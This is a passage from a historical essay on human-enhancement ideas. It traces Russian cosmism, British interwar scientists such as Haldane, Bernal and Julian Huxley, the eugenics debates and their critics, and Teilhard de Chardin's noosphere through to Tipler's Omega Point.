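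### What the 1920s tried

After the revolution of 1917, some Russians expected human nature to change along with the government. The Biocosmists, a group of anarchists and poets formed around 1920, made the largest demands. Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment* quotes their manifesto, which claimed a "right to exist (immortality, resurrection, rejuvenation) and the freedom to move in cosmic space". They published two short-lived journals, filled mostly with poems against death, and when Lenin died in 1924 they announced a programme to resurrect him. The group had no laboratory and soon dissolved.

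Alexander Bogdanov was a physician who helped lead the early Bolsheviks until Lenin pushed him out of the party's leadership before the revolution. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), Martians prolong their lives by exchanging blood. Bogdanov reasoned that each organism has strengths another lacks, so an old person would gain vigour from a young partner, who would gain the older one's immunity to disease. In 1926 he became director of a new state institute for blood transfusion in Moscow, where he tried the exchanges on volunteers and on himself. He reported better eyesight and less hair loss, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the transfusions had caused these changes.

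In March 1928 Bogdanov exchanged about a litre of blood with a student who had tuberculosis and had suffered from malaria. Both men fell ill. The student recovered, but Bogdanov died two weeks later. Doctors then tested only for the main blood groups and did not know about the Rh factor, and his eleven earlier exchanges may have primed his body to react. Hagemeister traces the experiments to archaic ideas of blood as the seat of life and suggests that the occultist Rudolf Steiner influenced them, though he indicates that his source for this influence, a report that Bogdanov attended Steiner's lectures, is unconfirmed. Bogdanov's successors built one of the first national blood services, which saved lives through ordinary transfusions.

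Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker and poet, wanted to remake people by retraining their movements. He founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow in 1920 and adapted the time-and-motion studies of the American engineer Frederick Taylor. His staff fixed small lamps to a worker's arm and hammer and photographed the paths of light. They divided the hammer blow into stages and taught each one separately. Beginners held a hammer moved by a machine until the rhythm became a habit. Gastev looked forward to workers so uniform that letters or numbers could replace their names. The institute and its branches gave short courses to several hundred thousand people, by far the widest reach of any of these projects. The courses trained bricklayers and fitters but did not remake people as Gastev had hoped. The police arrested him in 1938, and he was shot the next year.

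Leon Trotsky ended *Literature and Revolution* (1923), a book of criticism, by forecasting a higher human type. He expected people to bring breathing, digestion and reproduction under conscious control, to breed and train themselves into a "superman", and to raise the average person to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. He offered no method and set up no research. Stalin expelled him from the Soviet Union in 1929.

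The "New Soviet Man" that the state eventually promoted was a literate, disciplined worker loyal to the party, and officials tried to produce him with schools, factories and prison camps. By the official count, about twelve thousand convicts died building the White Sea canal. In 1934 the writer Maxim Gorky, who thought Fedorov a remarkable and original thinker, helped edit a book that praised the project for reforging the convicts who dug the canal.

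### Zamyatin's reply

Yevgeny Zamyatin, who had been a Bolshevik as a student and had designed icebreakers, finished the novel *We* by 1921. Its narrator, D-503, is building a spaceship called the *Integral*, which is meant to bring other planets under the rule of reason. In his country, the One State, people have numbers for names and live behind glass walls. They follow a timetable and chew each mouthful fifty times, and D-503 regards the timetable as the fulfilment of Taylor's work.

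D-503 falls in love with a rebel, I-330. When he insists that the revolution which founded the One State was the last, she asks him, as a mathematician, to name the last number. He can't, because there isn't one, and she says the same is true of revolutions. The government then discovers that imagination is located in a small knot of the brain and orders everyone to have the knot burned out with X-rays. After his operation, D-503 calmly watches I-330 being tortured and feels sure that reason will win.

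In *We*, Zamyatin identified a real difficulty with any plan to redesign people, though a novel can't prove what would happen. Planners normally have to satisfy the wishes people already have, and complaints show where a plan has failed. If planners can also change those wishes, everyone may be content under a very bad plan, so their contentment is no longer evidence that the plan is good. Soviet censors blocked the novel's publication in the Soviet Union until 1988, though an English translation appeared in New York in 1924.

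### Whether cosmism was a school

According to a popular story, the young Tsiolkovsky got the idea of space travel from Fedorov and passed it on to Soviet engineers, so Fedorov's plan to raise the dead eventually led to Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight. The Space Review gives the first part of this story, stating that Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov at sixteen and learned his ideas, but notes some controversy about how much they influenced him.

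The version of Tsiolkovsky's memoirs printed after his death says that he "met" Fedorov in a Moscow library in the 1870s, but Siddiqi checked the pencilled manuscript and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" him. The two apparently never spoke. Tsiolkovsky mentioned Fedorov nowhere else and said that Jules Verne first got him thinking about rockets. The link between Tsiolkovsky's philosophy and the early rocket engineers is just as weak. Sergei Korolev, who led the design of Sputnik, and Valentin Glushko, who built the engines for Gagarin's flight, grew up reading Yakov Perelman's popular science books. Siddiqi found no sign that the early engineers had read Tsiolkovsky's philosophy. Hundreds of veterans and insiders published memoirs in the 1990s, when they could write freely, and none named mysticism as the inspiration.

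Hagemeister goes further and calls Russian cosmism an "invention of a tradition". Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky used the name. Enthusiasts started holding annual Tsiolkovsky Readings in Kaluga in 1966, and the term appeared in a philosophical encyclopedia in 1970. In the late 1970s the literary scholar Svetlana Semenova and others began publishing on Fedorov. They placed Tsiolkovsky in the same tradition, along with the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who had probably never heard of Fedorov. Even *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, a more sympathetic account, dates the first identification of the group to the Readings of the late 1960s. Hagemeister also points out that Tsiolkovsky, supposedly Fedorov's disciple, contradicted him on the main question, because Tsiolkovsky's belief that atoms are recycled leaves no room for resurrecting particular people.

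Hagemeister is less convincing when he says that esoteric teachings of redemption motivated Tsiolkovsky's technical work. He shows that Kaluga was a centre of Theosophy, a movement that mixed occult beliefs with Eastern religion, and that Tsiolkovsky borrowed from it. But Tsiolkovsky published his rocket paper eleven years before his first philosophical booklet. He did predict human immortality in a 1911 supplement to the paper, so he held such hopes fairly early, but this doesn't show they led him to the rocket equation.

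In *The Concept of Russian Cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, Aleksandrov defends the cosmists, complaining that Hagemeister attacks a mixture put together in the 1980s instead of judging each thinker separately. He argues that magic and experimental science master nature in different ways, so a shared ambition to master it doesn't make rocketry occult. He also says that the leading cosmists had no common political programme and often held opposite views. The first two points are fair, but the third supports Hagemeister's claim that the cosmists didn't form a school. Tumarkina (2020) defends cosmism as a set of constructive ideas for a world threatened by environmental damage and modern weapons, a defence that doesn't depend on who grouped the ideas together.

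Fedorov had a few real followers, whose books had tiny print runs. Young's *Russian Cosmists* (2012) has short sections on several of them, including the poet Alexander Gorsky and his friend Nikolai Setnitsky, who continued to promote Fedorov's Common Task in the 1920s. Historians may still group thinkers who never met, as they do with the Gnostics, but the grouping is not evidence that one influenced another. Diwan (2022) argues in *Melhoramento humano, ectogênese e imortalidade* that cosmist ideas spread to British and American geneticists and helped to shape transhumanism. Showing this would require evidence that someone in Britain or America had read the cosmists' books, because people in several countries were by then drawing similar hopes from Darwin and the new biology.

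### The revivals

In 2011 the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative, which set dates for four stages towards immortality. By 2020 people were to control a robot body through a link to the brain. By 2025 surgeons would move a dying person's brain into such a body, by 2035 engineers would copy the personality into an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies made of light. In 2012 Itskov wrote to the billionaires on the *Forbes* list, offering to help them become immortal. The first two dates have passed. Paralysed patients have moved robotic arms with brain implants, which is part of the first stage, but no surgeon has kept a human brain alive in a machine. KrioRus, a company founded by other Russian transhumanists in 2005, freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them later. This is closer to what Fedorov wanted, though it excludes people whose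 bodies have already decayed.

Artists have treated cosmism more freely. The artist Anton Vidokle made three films about it between 2014 and 2017, and e-flux Journal (2018), which he helps to edit, devoted an issue to it. Fedorov appeals to artists partly because he valued museums, which he wanted to turn into places where people study the dead in order to bring them back to life. e-flux's *No Man's Space* claims that cosmism influenced painters as different as Malevich and Kandinsky. Cosmism certainly influenced Vasily Chekrygin, a known follower of Fedorov, but for the other painters the claim has the same problem as the story about the rockets, since many painters of the time were interested in the cosmos and few can have seen one of the 480 copies of Fedorov's book.

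Nationalists have also found a use for cosmism. Siddiqi quotes a cosmist who wrote in 1998, during a national crisis, that Tsiolkovsky's legacy could become a basis for Russia's "national revival". Members of the Izborsky Club, a conservative group that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012, present cosmism as a spiritual Russian alternative to Western transhumanism. The artist Hito Steyerl has joked that cosmism promises to redeem everybody, except maybe those who aren't Russian. The nationalist version conflicts with Fedorov's own view that national pride was a sin.

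The Russian government's interest in long life owes more to medicine than to cosmism. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants, and Putin's interpreter said that repeated transplants might bring immortality. Putin did not mention the cosmists, though some journalists were reminded of them. A national health project that began the same year and runs to 2030 funds research on ageing and aims to give living people longer, healthier lives.

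## British scientists between the wars and the word transhumanism

The British scientists who took up such hopes in the 1920s had laboratories, university posts and many readers. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist at Cambridge, imagined children growing outside the womb. J. D. Bernal, who studied crystals with X-rays, imagined the adult brain living outside the body. The zoologist Julian Huxley wanted humanity to direct its own evolution, and in 1951 he began to call this belief "transhumanism". All three were writing when eugenics was still respectable. Some of their best critics came from their own circle.

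### Haldane on birth outside the womb

Haldane's *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) expanded a paper he had read to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, in February 1923. The American edition went through nine printings in fourteen months. According to the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, the book launched To-day and To-morrow, a series of short books about the future.

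Haldane presented his main prediction as an imaginary history essay, written 150 years later by "a rather stupid undergraduate". In it, two scientists produce the first "ectogenetic" child, grown entirely outside the womb, in 1951. They take an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident, keep it alive in fluid and fertilize several of its eggs, but they need four years to learn how to nourish the embryos. France adopts the method officially and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year this way. By the student's time, fewer than 30 per cent of British children are "born of woman".

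The method requires very few parents. In its perfected form, an ovary lives for twenty years and releases an egg every month, and about nine eggs in ten become babies, so one woman could have about 216 children (20 × 12 × 0.9). In the student's account, countries choose a small number of superior people as ancestors, and each generation produces more first-class music and fewer thieves. Haldane mocked the "eugenic official" of other people's forecasts, a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer who would assign couples to each other. But his own scheme would control parenthood more tightly than the official could, because most people would have no descendants, even though they could love whom they liked.

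Haldane knew that many readers would find this disgusting, and he tried to explain why. By a biological invention he meant a new relationship between people and other living things, or between people themselves. He counted six so far: the domestication of animals, of plants and of the fungi that make alcohol, a prehistoric change in what men found beautiful in women, the killing of bacteria, and birth control. An inventor in physics or chemistry seems to insult a god, he wrote, but "every biological invention is a perversion". His example was milk, which is meant to pass from a mother to her young, but which people take from a cow, drink and let rot into cheese. Anyone can still feel the original disgust by imagining drinking one of the cow's other secretions. Yet milking had come to seem so natural that Haldane's contemporaries disliked the idea of doing it by electricity. He concluded that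 biological inventions tend to begin as perversions and end as rituals.

Haldane's examples are a good reason not to rely on disgust to predict what people will accept, but they don't show that people are right to accept it. He also listed only inventions that had lasted. A list of practices that people found disgusting, tried and gave up would suggest a different rule.

Part of Haldane's forecast has come true. In 1978 an Englishwoman gave birth to the first child conceived in a laboratory dish, and in 2017 doctors in Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. But nobody has brought a human embryo from fertilization to birth without a womb. Progress Educational Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus* says Haldane thought ectogenesis could liberate women. He did write that separating reproduction from sexual love would make mankind free in a new sense,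 but he went on to describe the freedom to change a nation's character by selective breeding.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane in *Icarus* (1924). He argued, in Bostrom's summary, that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly help people to harm one another. Haldane had hoped that science would make injustices so intolerable that people would end them, just as he thought modern weapons were pushing nations towards a world government. Russell expected powerful groups to use science to stay powerful. He thought governments would gain the right to sterilize people they considered unfit and would start with the mentally disabled, which he approved of. He expected them eventually to treat opposition as proof of imbecility. *Daedalus* has no answer to this, because Haldane never explained who would choose the ancestors or how anyone could remove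 those who did the choosing.

### Bernal's three enemies

Bernal (1929) took the title of *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* from the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies. For him, the world is inanimate nature, the flesh is the living body, and the devil is people's own desires, fears and stupidities. He tried to predict progress against each enemy as if nothing else would change, and then combined the results. He was still in his twenties when he wrote the book, and Verso Books' *Red Scientist* dates the writing to before and during his conversion to Marxism.

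Bernal wanted people to leave the Earth because it catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's energy. He designed a home for them in space, a mostly hollow globe ten miles across. The builders would hollow out an asteroid about a hundred yards wide, use the rock for a first shell, then enlarge it with material from other asteroids, moons or the rings of Saturn. A thin, hard, transparent skin would let in sunlight. Beneath it, a fluid like chlorophyll, or some electrical device, would capture the energy. Stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon would lie farther in, followed by the machinery that controlled the air, made the food and recycled all waste. Twenty or thirty thousand people would float in the middle, some wearing short wings.

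Bernal claimed that a spherical interior eight miles across would hold as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square, allowing fifty feet of air above the ground. His arithmetic is sound. A sphere with a radius of 4 miles has a volume of (4/3) × π × 4³, or about 268 cubic miles, which would cover some 28,000 square miles to a depth of fifty feet. The countryside would cover only 22,500. But he was too confident that people would adjust to weightlessness. Astronauts lose bone and muscle, which is one reason later space habitats were designed to spin.

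Bernal preferred surgery to breeding as a way to change the body. He wrote that eugenists might produce beautiful people who lived to 120 but would not alter the species, and he thought Haldane's plan to change heredity was slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do. He argued that the body is a wasteful way to keep a brain working, because civilized people live more and more by thinking while their limbs use nine tenths of the energy in their food. That figure must be too high, since the brain alone uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy.

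In Bernal's scenario, people would start life in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder, where it would float in a fluid like the one that surrounds it in the skull. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system would supply the brain with blood. The surgeons would connect its nerves to telescopes, microscopes, radio receivers and mechanical arms, which the patient would have to learn to use. The brain might last 300 or even 1,000 years. Bernal noted that experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive by supplying it with blood.

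Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can connect to a machine, it can also connect to another person's brain, by wire or by radio. People would first exchange thoughts, and later feelings and memories, until several brains worked as one mind and divided the labour. When an old brain died, a new one would replace it, and the group would already share the dead brain's memories, so the compound mind could live for ever. Engineers might eventually replace the brain cells with synthetic parts. In the final stage, Bernal imagined beings made of scattered atoms that communicated by radiation, or perhaps beings made of light.

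Bernal assumed that consciousness would continue through these replacements. In the compound mind, an old member still dies, though others keep its memories. This would not satisfy someone who wanted to survive as himself, as Zabolotsky did when he read Tsiolkovsky. Bernal answered that members would feel part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical believer feels part of a sect, which might make death easier to bear but would not prevent it.

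Bernal thought the devil would be the hardest enemy to beat, because people might not want any of this. If psychologists learned to satisfy ordinary desires, humanity might settle down for good to eating, singing and making love. Many people already hated machines, and Bernal admitted to some distaste for the bodily changes himself. He therefore considered whether the species might divide. Scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves and move into space. Everyone else would keep the Earth, which might become "a human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed. He also mentioned that the transformed might feel obliged "in self-defence" to reduce the numbers of the rest.

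Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split: science needs talented recruits from the whole population, and scientists feel that they belong to humanity. He expected both obstacles to weaken, especially in a future Soviet state whose scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Russell had worried that rulers would use psychology to keep the masses docile. Bernal replied that a state run this way would be unstable unless the rulers were scientists, because intelligent people shut out of power would rebel. This argument concerns how long the arrangement would last and gives the people in the zoo no reason to welcome it.

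In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones traces modern transhumanists' belief in inevitable technological progress partly to Marxist scientists such as Bernal. This criticism is only partly fair to Bernal's book, since he gave his scheme "about an even chance" and thought science might well stagnate. Dyson (1972) returned to the book in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Bernal's college, with great optimism about the uses of science.

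Olaf Stapledon, a philosopher who wrote fiction, used similar ideas in *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of eighteen human species over two billion years. Philip Ball recounts in Lit Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* that the Third Men create the Fourth, enormous brains in towers forty feet across, who enslave their makers. The brains eventually realize how much they miss without proper bodies and design a Fifth species that has them.

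### Eugenics on the left and the right

Bernal complained that eugenists would achieve too little, but many scientists and writers around him shared their aims. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) lists Haldane, the novelist H. G. Wells, the statistician Ronald Fisher, the biochemist Joseph Needham, the socialists Beatrice and Sidney Webb and the American geneticist Hermann Muller among those who at some point advocated some form of eugenics. Eugenists disagreed about politics. Many feared that the poor were having more children than the professional classes and blamed poverty on heredity, but Sidney Webb saw eugenics as a branch of social planning. He wrote that no consistent eugenist could believe in laissez-faire, because he had to "interfere, interfere, interfere!"

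Julian Huxley supported compulsory eugenics in the 1920s. He favoured segregating and sterilizing people whom doctors called feebleminded, and wanted society or the state to control the individual's right to have children. He also urged Britain to copy Sweden's state institute for racial biology. Muller, who was working in Moscow, by contrast called eugenics a "hopelessly perverted movement" of racial and class prejudice in *Out of the Night* (1935), and argued that nobody could judge people's heredity while they lived in such unequal conditions. He still wanted to breed better people, by inviting women to choose artificial insemination with the sperm of outstanding men. He gave the book to Stalin and soon afterwards left the country as a precaution. The zoologist Lancelot Hogben went further and accused British eugenists of inventing excuses for not improving workers' lives. Dunér finds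 no sharp divide between an older, coercive eugenics and a newer, reformed one, and Huxley's career supports her view, since he was president of the Eugenics Society as late as 1962.

Genetics gave another reason to doubt that compulsory sterilization would work. Suppose a disability appears only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, and one copy of the gene in a hundred is faulty. One person in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) then has the disability, but about one in fifty (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) carries a single faulty copy without showing it. If the state sterilizes everyone who has the disability, the carriers still pass the gene on. After *n* generations the share of faulty copies falls from *q* to *q*/(1 + *nq*), so halving it takes a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. The argument is weaker for genes that show their effect in every carrier, because selection works much faster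 on them. Haldane, who had helped work out the mathematics of selection, came to oppose compulsory sterilization and argued against it in *Heredity and Politics* (1938).

Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilization in 1931, and Britain never passed such a law, though it confined many people in institutions. By Bostrom's figures, American states forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, most of them mentally disabled. The Nazi government sterilized about 400,000 people and then turned to murder. Some critics now claim that research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) also descends from eugenics, but the membership of this British circle is not enough to show that.

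### Brave New World and The Abolition of Man

Aldous Huxley, Julian's younger brother, put Haldane's artificial wombs into *Brave New World* (1932). Ten World Controllers run a society of castes. Technicians stunt the embryos of the lower castes with chemicals or a lack of oxygen, recorded voices teach sleeping children to love their own caste, and a drug called soma keeps adults content. Bostrom points out that nobody in the novel uses technology to increase human abilities. One of the Controllers explains why by describing an experiment in which they settled Cyprus with 22,000 people of the highest caste. None of the settlers wanted to do the dull work, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. Haldane expected governments to select for talent, but rulers who care most about order may prefer people who are content with dull work.

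C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, thought the power to reshape people would be dangerous even under better rulers. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that what people call man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. If one generation learns to shape its descendants by eugenics and conditioning, everyone born later will be weaker, however good their machines, because somebody else will have already decided what they want. These "Conditioners", as Lewis called them, would have dismissed traditional morality as one more product of conditioning, so they would have only their natural impulses to guide them. Lewis concluded that once man's conquest of nature was complete, those impulses would govern humanity.

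Lewis's point about power applies directly to Haldane's chosen ancestors and to Bernal's zoo. It is a weaker objection to altering descendants in general, since parents and schools already shape children who never agreed to it, and children with better minds might find it easier to reject their makers' plans. His point about impulses holds only if nobody who steps outside traditional morality can have good reasons for choosing one future over another. Julian Huxley thought he had found such reasons in evolution.

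### How transhumanism got its name

Huxley believed that two world wars had destroyed people's confidence in the old creeds and that humanity needed a new religion based on science. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, he proposed that it adopt his own philosophy as its guide, but it declined. He had called this philosophy "scientific humanism" and then "evolutionary humanism", but neither name satisfied him.

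Dunér traced Huxley's choice of the word "transhumanism" to a private note of 11 February 1951. Huxley wrote that a character in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* uses the word "transhuman", and asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He liked "trans-" because it suggested transformation and sounded more forward-looking than "evolutionary". He used the word in a lecture in Washington that April, and his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" brought it to a wider audience. Many writers date the word to 1927, probably because Huxley also published a revised edition of a 1927 book in 1957.

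Others had used the word or a close relative of it before Julian Huxley. Dante had coined an Italian verb for passing beyond the human, and an English translator rendered it as "transhuman" in 1814. In 1937 the French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme*, meaning an ideology that would unite different kinds of humanism. The Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used "transhumanism" in an article of 1940. Harrison and Wolyniak think Huxley had probably read it, but Dunér notes that they offer no precise evidence and that Huxley and Lighthall never met or corresponded. Coutrot was a friend of Aldous Huxley, who might have passed the word on to his brother, though nobody can now establish whether he did.

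Julian Huxley's transhumanism rested on a theory of progress. He defined evolutionary progress as increasing control over the environment and independence from it. By that measure, he thought, natural selection had produced only one major advance in the past ten million years, the human species, and could produce no more. Any further progress depended on people, whom he called the "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". His measure almost guarantees that humans rank highest, because controlling the environment is what they do best. The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky preferred to measure progress by adaptability. Even if people can steer evolution, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to do so, or that they can learn from evolution which direction to choose. In a 1942 letter, Huxley's brother Aldous warned him that any religion concerned with a better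 future may become ruthless in pursuing it.

Huxley described his new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", while Max More, in a 1990 definition quoted by Lit Hub, looked forward to intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". Their views are closer than these phrases suggest, because Huxley expected the new existence to be as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human whose fossils are several hundred thousand years old. Huxley also had the whole species in mind, guided by a common creed and improved by eugenics, whereas later transhumanists have usually stressed each person's right to choose.

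Dunér proposes that transhumanism began as Huxley's private vision and later became a vision shared by many people, held together by the idea that humans should take control of their own evolution. She also observes that present-day transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length. They may therefore have reached the same idea without learning much from him, as the British scientists and the Russian cosmists seem to have done. Bernal was much closer than Huxley to present-day transhumanists in his hopes of replacing the body with machinery and linking minds together, though his book never uses the word "transhumanism".

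## Teilhard de Chardin, the noosphere and religious transhumanism

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who had helped to study the fossils of Peking man, finished *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1940. Rome refused him permission to publish it, and it appeared only in 1955, the year he died. He argued that evolution is leading towards a final union of minds with God, which he called the Omega Point. Julian Huxley wanted a religion without God, but he shared Teilhard's view that people should take charge of evolution, and he introduced the book's English edition in 1959. Most of the writers who later borrowed Teilhard's idea of a planet-wide mind left God out of it.

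### Teilhard's argument

Teilhard began by observing that matter had become more complex over time, as particles combined into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with nervous systems.

He then claimed that consciousness grows with complexity, as the brains of animals seemed to show. He thought nothing could appear in evolution that had not existed before in some fainter form, so he concluded that all matter has an inner side, too faint to notice in a stone. Tsiolkovsky had also believed that atoms feel, but Teilhard, unlike him, made their feeling the driving force of history. He distinguished "tangential" energy, which links things of the same kind and which physicists measure, from "radial" energy, which draws matter towards greater complexity and consciousness. He thought consciousness had crossed a threshold in human beings, as heated water does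 when it suddenly boils, so that they not only know things, as animals do, but also know that they know them.

Teilhard thought population pressure was forming a layer of thought around the planet, on top of the layer of life. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. Because the Earth is round, a growing population cannot keep spreading out, so people have to meet, trade and exchange ideas.

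Teilhard believed that greater complexity had always brought greater consciousness, so he expected humanity to draw together into a higher consciousness at Omega. He thought people would remain individuals within it, because he held that a true union, like love, makes its members more distinct.

Teilhard thought Omega could not simply be the result of this process but had to exist already, beyond the reach of death. He believed that only love can unite people without erasing them, and that they can love only someone who already exists. He also thought people would lose the will to go on if they believed that everything they achieved would die with the planet. He identified Omega with Christ and believed that at the end of the world, minds would leave matter behind and join God.

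Teilhard relied on Omega's attraction to make a good outcome likely, since growing contact between people might also end in tyranny or war. Even so, he admitted that evil might grow alongside good until humanity split in two. Anyone forecasting a computer network has little use for Omega's attraction, because no instrument can detect it, but a forecast that leaves it out also loses Teilhard's reason for expecting a good outcome.

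His starting point is also weaker than he supposed. Life began about as simple as it can be, so lineages that change at random can become more complex but not much simpler. The maximum complexity of living things will therefore tend to rise over time, even if nothing draws evolution in that direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument in *Full House* (1996) and pointed out that most living things are still bacteria.

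### Vernadsky's noosphere

The Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, whom enthusiasts later counted among the cosmists, lectured in Paris in the 1920s. Teilhard and his friend, the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, took an interest in his work on the biosphere. Vernadsky later adopted their new word, "noosphere", but unlike them he used it for a stage in the history of the Earth's crust. In an article published in America in 1945, he argued that human work had become a geological force. Factories, for example, had begun to make large amounts of metallic iron, which is rare in nature, and metallic aluminium, which had hardly existed on Earth before.

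Scientists can test this claim by measurement, without knowing whether a stone has an inner life. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and her colleagues in Israel estimated that the buildings, roads and other objects people have made now weigh about as much as all living things, not counting water. Vernadsky admitted that he could not explain how thought, which is not a form of energy, changes material processes. He also argued that democratic ideals were in tune with geology and that people could therefore face the future with confidence. This argument is weaker, because the same human power can also do harm, such as poisoning a river.

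### Medawar's review and the Church's warning

One critic thought Teilhard's book might be the book of the century, and Towers, in *Teilhard de Chardin*, doubted that English reviewers had ever praised a book by a Catholic priest so highly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called its success "a mystery and a portent" in a 1960 review, reprinted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023).

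The immunologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, was much harsher. In his review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he called most of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits" (Medawar 1961). He excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had taken such trouble to deceive himself before deceiving others.

Teilhard asked people to read the book purely as a scientific treatise, but Medawar found hardly any scientific argument in it and thought its admirers mistook obscure prose for depth. He complained that Teilhard used words with an exact meaning in physics, such as energy and force, as metaphors and then drew conclusions as if he had meant them literally. Radial energy was the main example. Medawar thought the term might stand for something like the amount of information in an arrangement, but he saw no reason to equate that with consciousness.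 A telephone directory, for example, contains a great deal of information but is not conscious. Medawar also quoted Teilhard's remark that the best guarantee of a thing happening is that it seems vitally necessary to us. Teilhard's case for Omega depends on this principle, but a cure for every disease may also seem vitally necessary without being guaranteed.

Theodosius Dobzhansky, an admirer of Teilhard, conceded that the book was not pure science but valued it as an attempt to bring science, philosophy and faith together. This is a reasonable defence of Teilhard's purpose, but it gives up his claim that evidence leads to Omega. Some Catholics had philosophical doubts too. *Science Survey*, a column in the Dominican journal *Blackfriars*, suggested settling how much of the interest in Teilhard came from a confusion about evolution before looking for theological insight or heresy. It also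 described an argument by Anthony Kenny, then a priest, that Teilhard rejected Descartes's conclusions about the mind but never escaped his assumptions.

On 30 June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department that guarded doctrine, warned bishops and heads of seminaries to protect young people from Teilhard's works. It left his science aside but found "ambiguities and indeed even serious errors" in his theology, without listing the errors. Teilhard had been in trouble since the 1920s over original sin. If evil is a by-product of an unfinished universe, it is hard to say what Adam's fall changed or what Christ came to repair. His account of the mind also raised a difficulty, because the Church teaches that God creates each soul directly. The International Theological Commission, in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), repeated that the appearance of a personal being in the material universe requires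 "a direct action of God".

The Jesuit theologian Henri de Lubac published a long defence of Teilhard's orthodoxy in 1962, the same year as the warning. The Vatican reaffirmed the warning in 1981, but later popes have been kinder. In 2009 Benedict XVI praised Teilhard's vision of the whole cosmos as an act of worship, and Francis cited him in an encyclical in 2015.

### The noosphere as a network

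Teilhard described radio, television and the first electronic computers as parts of the noosphere's nervous system. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan took up this idea in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), arguing that electronic media extend people's senses outside their bodies and that Teilhard's noosphere was a technological brain for the world. McLuhan, a devout Catholic, did not think this brain was divine. He expected fear to pervade a world in which everyone affects everyone else. In a 1969 letter, he called the electronic environment a "reasonable facsimile" of the mystical body of Christ and a work of the Antichrist.

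Early internet enthusiasts were more hopeful. A 1995 article in *Wired* presented Teilhard as a prophet of the network, and from 1996 the Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen ran a group that studied the "global brain". This idea compares the network to a brain, with people or computers as neurons and links as synapses, and the links that people use most grow stronger.

The comparison helps explain how a search engine can rank pages by counting links that nobody planned as a whole. It doesn't show that the network has a mind or that its users will come to agree. Cells in one body share the same genes and live or die together, whereas two people online may want to ruin each other. The blogger at Club Troppo thinks social media has so far driven people into conflict, though he hopes they may learn to use it better. The International Theological Commission similarly observed that online exchange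 splits society into groups held together by "likes". Teilhard expected that being pressed together on one planet would unite people, but so far it has also given them more to fight about.

### Tipler's collapsing universe

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, tried to recast the Omega Point as a theory of physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse to a point. He argued that intelligent machines descended from human technology would by then have spread through all of space, and that they could carry out infinitely many computations before the end.

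The machines would get their energy from the collapse of the universe. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation becomes hotter in that direction, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. In simple models, the total energy of this uneven motion grows as 1/*R*³, where *R* is the size of the universe, while the temperature *T* grows as 1/*R*. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the number of bits the machines could erase grows as 1/*R*², without limit as *R* approaches zero.

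The collapse would last only a finite time, but Tipler measured life by the number of thoughts. If one thought takes a second, the next half a second, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many fit into two seconds. The machines would also have to steer the collapse, squeezing space in one direction after another, so that light could keep crossing the universe and keep its parts in contact.

Tipler wanted to use this computing power to raise the dead. He estimated that a human being can be in at most 10 to the power of 10⁴⁵ physical states. Because that number is finite, an infinite computer could simulate every possible person, including everyone who ever lived. It would not need the original particles that Fedorov wanted to collect. But it would also produce a vast number of people who never existed. Tipler also had to assume that an exact simulation of a dead person is that person.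 He identified the final state with God and predicted that it would give everyone a good life out of compassion.

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* in *Nature* and called it a masterpiece of pseudoscience. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), took Tipler's physics seriously but rejected his theology, arguing that beings with unlimited computing power need not be good or care about the dead.

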